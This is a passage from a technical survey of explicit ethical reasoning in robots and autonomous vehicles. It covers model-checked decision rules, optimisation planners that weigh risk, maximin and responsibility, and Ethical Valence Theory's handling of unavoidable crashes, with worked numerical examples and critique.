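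In the experiments, a marked zone represented the danger, a hole in the ground, and small wheeled robots represented people. A collision scored 4 and a fall into the hole scored 10. If every action was equally safe for the "human", the robot continued towards its goal. Otherwise it chose the least dangerous action for the human, which could mean getting in the way on purpose.

The robot succeeded every time when one human was in danger. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9% (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*). In some runs it could easily have reached one of them but lost both because it kept switching between them. Winfield attributes this "dithering" to the robot's half-second cycle, which let it reverse its decision repeatedly. A test that scored each choice separately could miss this fault, since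 either rescue was a good choice and the failure came from switching.

The robot's ethics are narrowly consequentialist. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), its builder called it an "ethical zombie" because hard-coded rules compel its decisions and it cannot justify them afterwards. Dennis and Fisher (2018) add in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that simulation suits some moral considerations much better than others. A simulator can predict that two bodies will collide, but it can't help determine whether an action threatens someone's free will.

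### What a proof establishes

Dennis and colleagues set out to prove that such a robot chooses as intended. They rewrote its decision software for model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of a system for one that violates a stated property. Their version first selected the actions with the best outcomes for humans, then compared only those actions by their outcomes for the robot.

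They tested it in a simulated world of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might step towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that a human never fell in if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. It could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person.

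The second human still had about a 72% probability of falling into the hole. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way. The software looked only one action ahead and did not check whether its first move would make a later rescue impossible. The proof still holds because it covers only moments when a safe path exists.

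Next, Dennis and colleagues tested the decision software outside any particular environment. They gave it four abstract actions and tried all 65,536 combinations of four possible bad outcomes across those actions. The software chose an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if all the others were predicted to do the same. It sacrificed the robot only if every alternative would put a human or the robot in the hole, or involve a human in a collision.

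The proof therefore shows that the software will lose the robot rather than let it bump into someone. Dennis and colleagues consider priorities this rigid too simple for many situations. They suggest that a robot might acceptably move "too close" to a person to avoid its own destruction, but their language could not express this. The proof confirmed that the software follows its ranking, and it would equally have confirmed this for a ranking that put the robot first. As they say, the method assumes that someone has already settled the priorities.

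The proof also doesn't establish that the facts used in the ranking are correct. Each theorem concerns predicted outcomes, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stop, the software can let her fall without violating any of them. The same limitation applies to ETHAN, a later system for unmanned aircraft that Dennis and Fisher describe. Its planner labelled each plan with the principles it would break, such as a rule of the air or the ban on colliding with people. Model checking showed that ETHAN broke a principle only when the other plans were worse, but this result depends on the labels being correct. Dennis and Fisher note that case studies of these systems either gathered such facts in very simple ways or relied on an "oracle" to supply them.

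A complete self-driving car is much harder to verify formally than a small decision module. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full formal verification of complex systems as unrealistic, partly because they contain components that don't work with symbols, and predicts particular difficulty where a machine learns new ethical principles. If a car combines a neural network with a separate rule-checking layer, a proof could verify the layer's logic but would not show that the network had recognised a cyclist.

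### Recent work on verification

Researchers have since extended the verification work to more kinds of systems. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, a mathematical notation for states and transitions between them, to specify and check models that base ethical decisions on estimates of risk. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes checking ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, not only when the system picks a plan. Users can set the priorities that resolve conflicts between principles, and the system explains how it resolved each conflict.

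*Formal Raising* also describes how Priya and Rao use a logic of obligation and time to state how a system must behave over a period. They applied it to loan predictions and to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith combine a logic of obligation with formal verification in a drone case study that allows for changing surroundings and more than one machine. Dennis and colleagues had said that their own language could not handle changing context, among other things.

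The field is also training newcomers through the Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR) workshop, which aims to bring together British work on formal methods for machine ethics and to involve the humanities and social sciences. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) reports on the workshop's tutorial at the start of December.

GenEth's own method seems to have attracted fewer successors. Anderson and Anderson connected the program to a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, which chose between actions such as charging itself, reminding a patient about medication and alerting an overseer. In *GenEth*, a longer journal article, Anderson and Anderson (2018) still argued for explicit principles drawn from a consensus of ethicists. In July 2025 Winfield wrote that no ethical robots existed outside research and none seemed likely for some years.

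## Moral principles as constraints and costs in a motion planner

GenEth ranks actions that someone has already described in numbers. A motion planner has to find an action for itself, many times a second, from a huge range of steering and braking commands. Engineers treat this as an optimisation problem. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton pointed out that optimisation already has counterparts to two of the main moral theories, because its costs behave like consequences and its constraints like duties.

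### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

The Stanford group steers its cars with model predictive control. The controller uses a model of how the car responds to commands to predict the car's motion over the next few seconds. It finds the lowest-cost sequence of commands that satisfies every constraint, but carries out only the first step. Then it measures where the car is and solves the problem again.

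For a car that should keep to the middle of its lane and steer smoothly, Gerdes and Thornton use this cost:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, δ(i) is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A larger C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift a little farther from the path.

The sum the planner minimises could in principle include injuries and deaths, and minimising it would then be a mathematical form of consequentialism. A constraint works like a deontological duty because the controller rejects any path that hits a pedestrian, however smooth the ride.

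Gerdes and Thornton think a car needs both constraints and costs. If it used only costs, a programmer might have to weight a collision a million times as heavily as a jerk of the wheel, and weights that far apart can make the controller issue extreme or rapidly changing commands. A car that used only constraints would have no fallback when every path violates one.

The usual remedy is a slack variable, s, which measures how far a path breaks a constraint. The controller may break the constraint but pays a price W for each unit:

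minimise J + W × s, where s ≥ 0 and the car goes no further than s over the line

A planner can assign different penalties for violating different constraints, which roughly ranks them. Gerdes and Thornton suggest three rules modeled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to follow the first rule. It should not hit anything else, unless that is the only way to follow the first two.

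The rules refer to collisions rather than harm because a car can sort objects into three classes much more easily than predict injuries. As a result, the car would cause serious property damage to avoid bruising a pedestrian. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept that in exchange for clear rules.

Weighting rules doesn't rank them strictly, since a large violation of a lightly weighted rule can outweigh a small violation of a heavily weighted one. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes an earlier planner that avoids this by ranking the road users and minimising the collision risk of each in turn, so the risk to a lower-ranked road user can't outweigh the risk to a higher-ranked one.

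### What it costs to cross a double line

Gerdes and Thornton's main example is a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking the car's lane. The car can stop behind the obstacle, pass on the left across a double yellow line, or pass on the right along the shoulder.

Suppose stopping has a cost of 50 for lost travel. Passing the obstacle on the left has a cost of 12 for the extra steering and for leaving the middle of the lane, and it takes the car 2 metres over the line. If a hard constraint forbids crossing the line, the car stops and stays there. If crossing instead carries a penalty of W per metre, passing has a total cost of 12 + 2W, which is less than 50 when W is below 19. The car therefore drives round the obstacle if the penalty is 10 and waits if it is 30. A separate constraint against collisions still keeps it from pulling out in front of oncoming traffic.

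Gerdes and Thornton give two reasons for treating the double line as a cost rather than a constraint. First, a car that waits forever behind an obstacle blocks everyone behind it. Second, human drivers already treat many traffic laws as costs. They cross double lines to get round double-parked cars, and they roll through stop signs so routinely that Google's early self-driving cars, which waited for others to stop, had trouble at four-way junctions. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggest making collision avoidance a constraint and obedience to traffic law a cost.

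Slack is introduced for dilemmas, in which the car cannot satisfy every constraint. But a car behind a parked van can satisfy all of them by not moving. With a penalty above 19, it would cross the line only if it could not stop, so the rule would still resemble a duty with an exception for emergencies. To get the car past the van, an engineer has to set the penalty below 19, which lets the car break the rule merely to avoid delay. That seems harmless for a painted line, which matters mostly because it prevents crashes, but it would be much harder to defend for a limit on the risk to a pedestrian.

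In *Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning with Ethical Considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested these choices with an autonomous vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. Virtue ethics helped motivate the relative weights given to following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. Gerdes and Thornton had similarly suggested that an automated taxi could weight its passengers' comfort heavily, while an automated ambulance could keep a wide margin from pedestrians. The idea of a good chauffeur helps explain why a taxi's weights should differ from an ambulance's, but it doesn't determine the values of those weights.

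A constraint can also represent a whole moral theory. *Ethically compliant sequential decision making* (2021) describes systems that optimise a task while complying with a chosen theory, such as Ross's duties, virtue ethics or divine command theory. In driving simulations, the systems found the best behaviour that met each theory's requirements. With this approach, the system can't trade morality for speed, but somebody must first write the theory as a test that a program can apply.

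### Leben's rule for unavoidable crashes

Gerdes and Thornton's rules rank types of road user, so they give little help when every available path hits a pedestrian. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule for such cases in 2017. The car estimates each person's chance of surviving each manoeuvre, finds the lowest chance for each manoeuvre, and chooses the manoeuvre where it is highest.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) defends this maximin rule by arguing that moral intuitions evolved to make self-interested creatures cooperate, and that moral theories are better or worse solutions to the problem of getting them to do so. Leben argues that Rawls's contractarianism is the best solution, that it leads to maximin, and that it can be extended to dilemmas in which cooperation has already failed.

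The philosopher Geoff Keeling objects that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. Suppose six pedestrians are in danger:

| | First pedestrian survives | Each of the other five survives | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 10% | 100% | 10% | 5.1 |
| Swerve right | 11% | 11% | 11% | 0.66 |

Maximin requires the car to swerve right. The first pedestrian gains one percentage point, and each of the others loses 89. All six have a claim to be protected, and it is hard to see why such a small gain for one of them should determine which way the car goes.

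Leben could reply that Rawls's contractors choose rules without knowing who they will be, so they guard against the worst position. This defence of maximin depends on forbidding them to reason with odds. If each assumed an equal chance of being any of the six people, they would expect an 85% chance of survival on the left and 11% on the right, and self-interest would favour the left. Rawls had reasons for forbidding such reasoning when the choice concerned the basic institutions of a society, but they seem much weaker for a single swerve with six known people in the way.

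### How the Munich planner estimates risk

At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger and colleagues made maximin one term in a larger formula. Their planner, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, distributes risk all the time and has no special mode for dilemmas. The fullest account is Geisslinger's 2024 doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. Leben was one of its examiners.

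Every tenth of a second, the planner generates a set of possible paths for the next two seconds. A neural network predicts where other road users will be, as a spread of probabilities around the most likely position. From this the planner calculates the probability p that the car will collide with each of them, and multiplies it by the estimated harm H. The highest value along the path is the risk to that person:

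R = max (p × H)

To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how much a crash would change each party's speed. For party A, with mass m and speed v, and a collision angle α, the formula is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by nearly 48 km/h and the car's by a little over 2. A second formula converts this change into a number between 0 and 1:

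H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger fitted the three coefficients to American crash records, with separate values for people inside and outside vehicles. The last coefficient depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. H is the estimated probability of a serious injury (grade 3 or worse on a standard medical scale).

### Four principles in one formula

The planner then calculates a single risk cost for each path, where n is the number of risks it is comparing:

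J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

- The Bayes term is the average risk, J_B = (1/n) Σ R_i. It is the utilitarian part of the formula.
- The equality term, J_E, is the average of the differences |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of risks.
- The maximin term, J_M = (max H_i)^γ, depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent γ is at least 1 and brings the term into a similar range to the others.
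- The responsibility term is J_R = Σ r_i R_i, where r_i is between 0 and 1 and says how far a road user is responsible for the danger.

The first and last terms combine into (w_B / n) Σ (1 − r_i) R_i. If a pedestrian who crosses against a red light has r = 0.3, this part of the formula counts 70% of that pedestrian's risk. Because r is always below 1, the formula never rewards endangering a rule-breaker. Geisslinger adopted this form after noticing that a freely chosen weight could have rewarded it.

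The planner can hold a road user responsible for breaking a traffic rule, driving a heavy vehicle, or having had room to avoid the crash, as the rear driver usually has in a rear-end collision. To detect rule-breaking, it calculates the area each road user could lawfully reach and holds them responsible for collisions outside it. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that this method cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life.

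Geisslinger uses three invented choices to show why one principle isn't enough. The table gives each option's costs, with γ set to 1.

| Choice | Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | J_B | J_E | J_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50% chance of harm 1.0 | No risk | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1 | B | 50% chance of harm 0.6 | 50% chance of harm 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | Certain harm of 1.0 | Certain harm of 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
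| 2 | B | 10% chance of harm 0.1 | No risk | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | A | Certain harm of 0.6 | Certain harm of 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | B | 50% chance of harm 1.0 | 50% chance of harm 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |

Geisslinger expects many people to prefer option B each time. A planner using only the Bayes principle would choose A in the first case. One using only equality would choose A in the second, injuring two people as badly as possible to avoid a tiny difference in risk. One using only maximin would choose A in the third.

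### The cap on acceptable risk

Before it compares costs, the planner sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, on course for a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It chooses from the best level that contains any paths. For valid paths, it adds costs for discomfort and slow progress to the risk cost. If there are no valid paths, it uses only the risk cost.

The car may exceed the cap only when it has no acceptable alternative, so the cap is much closer to a duty than the rule against crossing a double line, which carries only a small penalty.

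In one simulation, the car comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks approaching. Without a cap, it overtakes because it is far below its target speed. A cap of one in ten million rules out every overtaking path, so the car stays behind the scooter. The cap works only if the car looks far enough ahead. In further experiments, a planner that looked one second ahead instead of two could not properly assess the danger of overtaking and might start a manoeuvre it would have rejected later.

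### What happened in 2,000 scenarios

The team tested the planner in CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenarios, some based on recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous. In the journal article, Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the principles equally and compared this "ethical" planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one, and exposed everyone else to less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

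The thesis repeated the comparison with weights from a survey and also tested three principles separately. Each figure below is the sum of the harm values from all the crashes. The row for other vehicles is the total for everyone outside the car minus the total for vulnerable road users.

| | Bayes | Equality | Maximin | Ethical mix | Selfish | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 9.32 | 14.74 | 16.26 | 9.48 | 8.97 | 12.30 |
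| Other vehicles | 4.00 | 4.61 | 6.55 | 4.23 | 3.16 | 8.63 |
| Vulnerable road users | 1.58 | 0.89 | 5.10 | 1.50 | 3.41 | 7.75 |
| Total | 14.90 | 20.24 | 27.91 | 15.21 | 15.54 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical mix cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56%. Harm to the self-driving car rose by 0.51 and harm to other vehicles by 1.07, so other motorists bore about two-thirds of the increase, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car. Of the six planners, the selfish one caused the least harm to other vehicles, perhaps because crashing into one is also dangerous for the car.

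The mix did hardly any better than its utilitarian part, the Bayes planner, which caused less total harm but slightly more harm to vulnerable road users (1.58 against 1.50). Maximin alone did very badly, and was worse than the selfish planner even for vulnerable road users. Because it ignores probability, it can choose a likely crash over an unlikely one that is only slightly more severe. This supports Keeling's general worry about focusing on the worst case, but it doesn't test Leben's own rule, which uses each person's chance of survival.

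Small differences in the table mean little because the simulations produced few accidents, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge, and the thesis gives no margins of error for the totals. The scenarios are also unusually hard. The winning planners in the two phases of a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36% and 50% of them. Other road users follow fixed paths and never brake for the car, so the team left responsibility out of the tests. The fall in harm to pedestrians and cyclists is more believable because it is large and agrees with the separate comparison of risks.

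Switching from selfish to ethical driving reduced total harm by just 0.33. Adding a cap of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner had a bigger effect, cutting the total from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter cap of one in a million raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulation, in which a car that slows down or stops may be hit by someone who would brake in real life.

### Who chose the weights

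Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example. To show how society might agree on the weights to use in practice, Geisslinger ran an online survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Participants made nine choices about two anonymous people. In one, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second no risk. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. Both options have the same average risk, so someone who chooses A prefers a lower maximum harm to a more equal distribution of risk. A program then found the weights that best fitted each participant's nine answers.

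After removing people who had answered any question in under two seconds, Geisslinger had 247 participants. About 80% were men, most were German, and many had come through LinkedIn. Their average weights were 53.5% for Bayes, 11.7% for equality and 34.7% for maximin. The formula could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% of random sets of answers, so it reflected some of their reasoning.

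Survey respondents did not agree, and their individual weights for maximin varied over about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise, not a consensus, and suggests that a future survey ask people which settings they could accept.

Another problem is that these weights don't mean the same thing in a car as they did in the survey. Harm in the survey was the amount of injury, from none to the greatest possible, but in the planner it is the probability of a serious injury. The survey questions also left out the exponent γ, which changes the size of the maximin term in the planner. A person who gave maximin a weight of 35% in the survey was therefore not endorsing the tradeoff the car makes with the same weight.

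The weights can also bring back the problem that the mixture was meant to solve. With the survey weights, the formula selects B in the first two of the three choices in the earlier table. In the third it selects A, as maximin alone does, because A has a cost of 0.51 and B has a cost of 0.62. A larger γ widens the gap. If the weights on Bayes and equality keep their relative sizes, the weight on maximin has to fall below about 13% before the formula selects B. Some people may well prefer A, but if they do, the example is a poor argument against using maximin alone.

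Testing the principles one at a time gives totals from 14.90 to 27.91, so extreme weights matter a great deal. These tests reveal little about moderate changes to the weights, which anyone could investigate with the team's open code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Running all the scenarios takes about 48 hours on a suitable computer.

The survey also left out the weight given to risk relative to speed and keeping to the route, which Geisslinger set by experiment and then held fixed. This weight may be the most important of all, because the standard planner, which gives risk no weight, caused nearly twice as much harm as the ethical one. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), by another of the planner's designers, lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

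The comment *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) started a debate about the principles themselves. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the criticism as being that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. The planner's designers already knew about such conflicts, since Geisslinger's three choices depend on them. But a weighted sum only settles a conflict, without justifying why the winning principle should prevail in that case.

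### How far to trust the harm estimates

Gerdes and Thornton doubted in 2016 that detailed injury calculations were worth much when a car could not be sure what the objects around it were. The Munich planner still has this problem, because its probabilities account for uncertainty about where other road users will go but not for errors in detecting or locating them. It assigns no risk value to a cyclist the cameras miss, so none of the four principles can protect that cyclist.

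Geisslinger lists several other faults. The prediction network assigns some probability to places where a vehicle cannot drive, which makes the estimated chance of a collision on the road too low. The harm formula gives a small positive value even when a crash would not change anyone's speed. The planner has no data on how many people are in another vehicle or where they are sitting. In the raw crash data, hits on the driver's side looked worse than hits on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is more likely to be occupied, so Geisslinger made the two sides equal.

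In the simulations, the car had the lowest calculated risks of any group but suffered the most harm. Geisslinger explains this mainly by the car's ability to hit fixed objects and the edge of the road, which the other road users cannot do because they follow fixed paths. Comparing the car's risk with a pedestrian's is doubtful if the calculation omits a major source of danger to the car.

### Real vehicles and newer planners

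Stanford tested its controller on a real vehicle, but Geisslinger left road tests of the Munich planner to future work with EDGAR, the university's converted Volkswagen van. The prototype needed about 2.7 milliseconds per path on one core of a laptop processor, so a hundred paths would take about 270 milliseconds. The car needs a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Geisslinger expects faster code and parallel processing to solve this. Calculating the ethical costs took about 0.1% of the additional computing time, and estimating collisions and harm took most of the rest.

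The Munich planner calculates everyone's collision risk from the car's own data, but a driver with the car in a blind spot is much less able to predict its movements. Tolksdorf and colleagues' 2026 planner estimates this uncertainty and averages the car's risk estimate with estimates from the other road users' perspectives. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each side. That seems wrong, since the Munich planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values.

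Li and Okhrin use the Munich measure of risk to train a car by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Their system, EthicAR, earns rewards for ordinary driving goals and accumulates a separate cost for risk. Training aims for the greatest reward that keeps the expected total cost below a threshold η:

maximise reward − λ × (risk cost − η), where λ ≥ 0

The program adjusts λ during training, increasing the penalty for risk when the car exceeds its risk budget. This sets the penalty automatically, but someone still has to choose the budget. The budget applies to the expected total risk over a whole drive, so the car could stay within it while occasionally exposing one person to a high risk. The Munich cap would prevent this whenever a safer path existed.

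Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so EthicAR replays them more often during training. Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR reduced ethical risk more than the baseline methods on recorded traffic with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. However, they estimated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by giving the system the paths those people actually took, with random noise added, whereas a car on the road would have to predict them.

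## Ethical Valence Theory, worked through one crash

Unlike the Munich planner, Ethical Valence Theory lets a car take account of people's age and gender if society wants it to. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, offer it as an "evaluation tool for the social acceptability" of a self-driving car's decisions. It is strictly a decision rule, because it selects the car's action when a crash is unavoidable, but people can use it to evaluate decisions by running it on imagined crashes to see what a given set of values would make the car do. Evans and colleagues describe their article as such a "what if" study, meant to help legislators and regulators.

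The theory came out of a French research project. Dogan writes in *Ethics policy for automated vehicles* that the project also aimed to find out whether end users would accept the proposed principles in simulated cases. The 2020 article includes no end users' judgments and tests the theory only on one invented crash, worked through at two speeds.

### Claims, valences and moral profiles

Evans and colleagues think people will refuse to adopt cars that offend common moral attitudes. But those attitudes include prejudice and selfishness, so a car shouldn't simply copy them. Evans's thesis, *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems*, presents Ethical Valence Theory as a way to balance what morality requires against what the public will accept.

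The theory calls the two sides of that balance claims and valences. Each road user has a moral claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. A valence is the claim's rank according to social acceptability.

Ethical Valence Theory draws most on contractualism in how it treats claims, so the car compares individuals' claims without adding them up. But the designers have to judge in advance whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and the car only applies the principle they chose.

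For valences, Evans and colleagues give an example ranking based on surveys that suggest western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable:

| Rank | Road user |
|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian aged 18 or under |
| B | Pedestrian aged 65 or over |
| C | Vehicle passenger aged 18 or under |
| D | Vehicle passenger aged 65 or over |
| E | Adult pedestrian |
| F | Adult vehicle passenger |

A vehicle's rank depends on who is in it. A car carrying a C and a D outranks one carrying a C and an F.

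The moral profile is the setting that decides how the passengers' safety is traded against that of others. The article describes two:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the car's passengers is not severe.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the car's passengers, as long as the risk to a road user with a higher valence is not severe.

### When the ethical module takes over

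In normal traffic an ordinary planner drives the car without using claims or valences. The planner has three duties: to avoid endangering the lives of passengers, to avoid endangering the lives of other road users, and to follow traffic regulations. The ethical module takes over when every available action would breach at least one duty. The software checks for collisions by representing vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares, then looking for actions that make two shapes overlap.

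If obeying the traffic code conflicts with avoiding harm to people, avoiding harm comes first. A car that could miss everyone by crossing a solid line would cross it. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper by the same team, treats only unavoidable collisions as dilemmas.

This switch limits what the theory covers. If a car squeezes past a cyclist, creating a small chance of a crash, the module doesn't activate, even though the car has shifted risk onto the cyclist.

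### From speed to expected harm

The module estimates the harm to each road user from the change in that person's speed:

h = c × |v_after − v_before|

When two vehicles collide, the calculation treats them as sticking together, so that they share one speed afterwards:

v_after = (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

A car that hits a wall stops. A pedestrian hit by a car takes on the car's speed, while the car's speed stays the same because it is so much heavier. The formula therefore gives the car's passengers a harm of zero when their car hits a pedestrian.

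The vulnerability constant c is meant to capture how fragile each road user is:

c = 1 / (1 − P)

P is the probability of a serious injury, defined as in the Munich planner. A probability of 10% gives a constant of 1.11, and 50% gives 2.

Evans and colleagues call a crash severe when the probability of such an injury reaches about 10%. They draw on crash research for a threshold of 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for a frontal crash between vehicles or into a wall. The other thresholds are 10.56 m/s for a rear crash, 5.56 m/s for a driver's-side crash and 6.39 m/s for a passenger's-side crash.

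The car may not end up where it aims. Evans and colleagues assume that it reaches the intended outcome 80% of the time and each neighbouring outcome 10% of the time. An action at the edge of the range has only one neighbouring outcome, so it succeeds 90% of the time. Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, weighted by these probabilities.

### The crash at 15 m/s

A self-driving BMW X5 is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a child and two adults inside. A child pedestrian is crossing the road ahead. A much lighter Citroën C-Zero, carrying a child and an elderly passenger, is coming the other way at the same speed, and there is a wall on the right. The BMW can swerve left into the Citroën, go straight on into the pedestrian or swerve right into the wall. In the example ranking, the pedestrian comes first, the Citroën second and the BMW third.

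| BMW aims at | Speed difference at impact | Harm to BMW if it hits that target | Expected harm to BMW | Expected harm to Citroën | Expected harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citroën | 23.1 m/s | 8.77 | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Pedestrian | 14.1 m/s | 0 | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Wall | 14.2 m/s | 15.80 | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

The BMW's expected harm from aiming at the pedestrian combines an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, a 10% chance of hitting the Citroën and a 10% chance of hitting the wall:

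0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46

All three speed differences are above their thresholds, so every option counts as a severe risk to the car's passengers. The altruist car would normally protect the child on foot, but only if the risk to its passengers is not severe. It therefore chooses the option with the lowest expected harm to its passengers (2.46), which is to run over the child.

The egoist car would normally protect its passengers, but the child and the people in the Citroën both outrank them and face severe risk. It therefore drives into the wall to minimise the expected harm to the child and the people in the Citroën.

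The table is slightly inconsistent. For the two swerves, Evans and colleagues use a 90% chance of success to calculate harm to the Citroën but 80% for harm to the BMW. With 90% throughout, the BMW's expected harm would be 7.89 for hitting the Citroën and 14.22 for the wall, and neither profile's choice would change.

### At half the speed, the profiles swap

Evans and colleagues then run the crash again with both vehicles travelling at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h).

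| BMW aims at | Speed difference at impact | Expected harm to BMW | Expected harm to Citroën | Expected harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citroën | 14.87 m/s | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian | 5.63 m/s | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| Wall | 6.07 m/s | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

The altruist car hits the wall to protect the child, which it can do because the impact speed of 6.07 m/s is below the threshold of 7.78 m/s. The egoist car can protect its passengers by hitting the child, and does so, because that impact would be at 5.63 m/s, below the threshold of 6.94 m/s.

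Each profile has a default and an exception. In a slow crash, the default applies and the car behaves as the profile's name suggests. The exception applies in a fast crash and gives priority to the other side. Because the two thresholds differ slightly, both profiles choose the wall if the car would reach the child and the wall at about the same speed, between 25 and 28 km/h.

The profile names could badly mislead a buyer. Someone who picks altruism out of concern for children gets a car that drives into a wall to spare a child a 20 km/h impact, but hits the child at 51 km/h. Someone who picks egoism gets a car that crashes into a wall at 51 km/h to spare a stranger, which is arguably the greater sacrifice.

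The altruist profile still makes some sense. Many people would accept a moderate injury, but not a grave one, to save a stranger, and Evans and colleagues defend the profile in roughly these terms. They expect it to calm fears of "killer cars" that sacrifice their own passengers. They think the egoist profile might be more acceptable to society if the valences favour vulnerable people. Both predictions describe what the profiles do in the fast crash better than their names do. A regulator who wanted people to choose between the profiles would do better to show them what each one does at several speeds.

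### Two versions of the severity test

The article's example and its printed algorithm apply the severity threshold differently. In the example, Evans and colleagues compare the threshold with the speed difference between the two parties, which makes a collision with the Citroën severe even at the lower speed. The algorithm compares it with the change in the BMW's own speed. The BMW is about twice as heavy as the Citroën, so it would lose only about 5.1 m/s, and the collision would not count as severe.

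This changes what the altruist car does in the slow crash, where it would now drive into the Citroën. All three options now pass the test, and both swerves leave the child on foot with the same expected harm of 0.56. The algorithm breaks the tie by choosing the swerve with less expected harm to the BMW's passengers, which is 4.08 if the car hits the Citroën and 4.86 if it hits the wall.

The people in the Citroën have an expected harm of 9.76, but the algorithm doesn't use this figure. It takes into account only the highest-ranked road user outside the self-driving car and then the car's own passengers. This is a serious gap, because under the theory everyone nearby has a claim. The gap is much easier to see in the algorithm than in the profile's one-sentence description.

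### Weaknesses in the harm estimate

The vulnerability constant has very little effect in the worked crash. At 15 m/s, harm divided by speed difference is about 1.11 both for the child on foot and for the BMW's passengers when they hit the wall. At the lower speed, it is 1 for both. The formula therefore assigns the same fragility to an unprotected child and a passenger in a large car, although the constant was supposed to reflect the difference between them.

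Harm also rises almost in proportion to speed, whereas the Munich planner's curve starts nearly flat and then climbs steeply. Evans and colleagues would have preferred to fit a curve to crash records, but open databases don't give speeds at impact. They acknowledge that estimates of harm will remain uncertain without details such as how each passenger is sitting.

The thresholds for vehicles are based on front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 who wore seat belts. That excludes everyone over 65 and most of the children, the two groups of passengers the example ranking puts first.

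Evans and colleagues say an advantage of the theory is that it doesn't rely completely on harm estimates, because valences matter too. By contrast, *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) considers a similar choice between two pedestrians and a rigid barrier, and suggests that a car could simply steer towards the least severe predicted injury. But Ethical Valence Theory still relies heavily on harm estimates. The valences were the same in the fast and slow crashes, and the severity test alone reversed both profiles' choices.

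### One step ahead, with perfect sight

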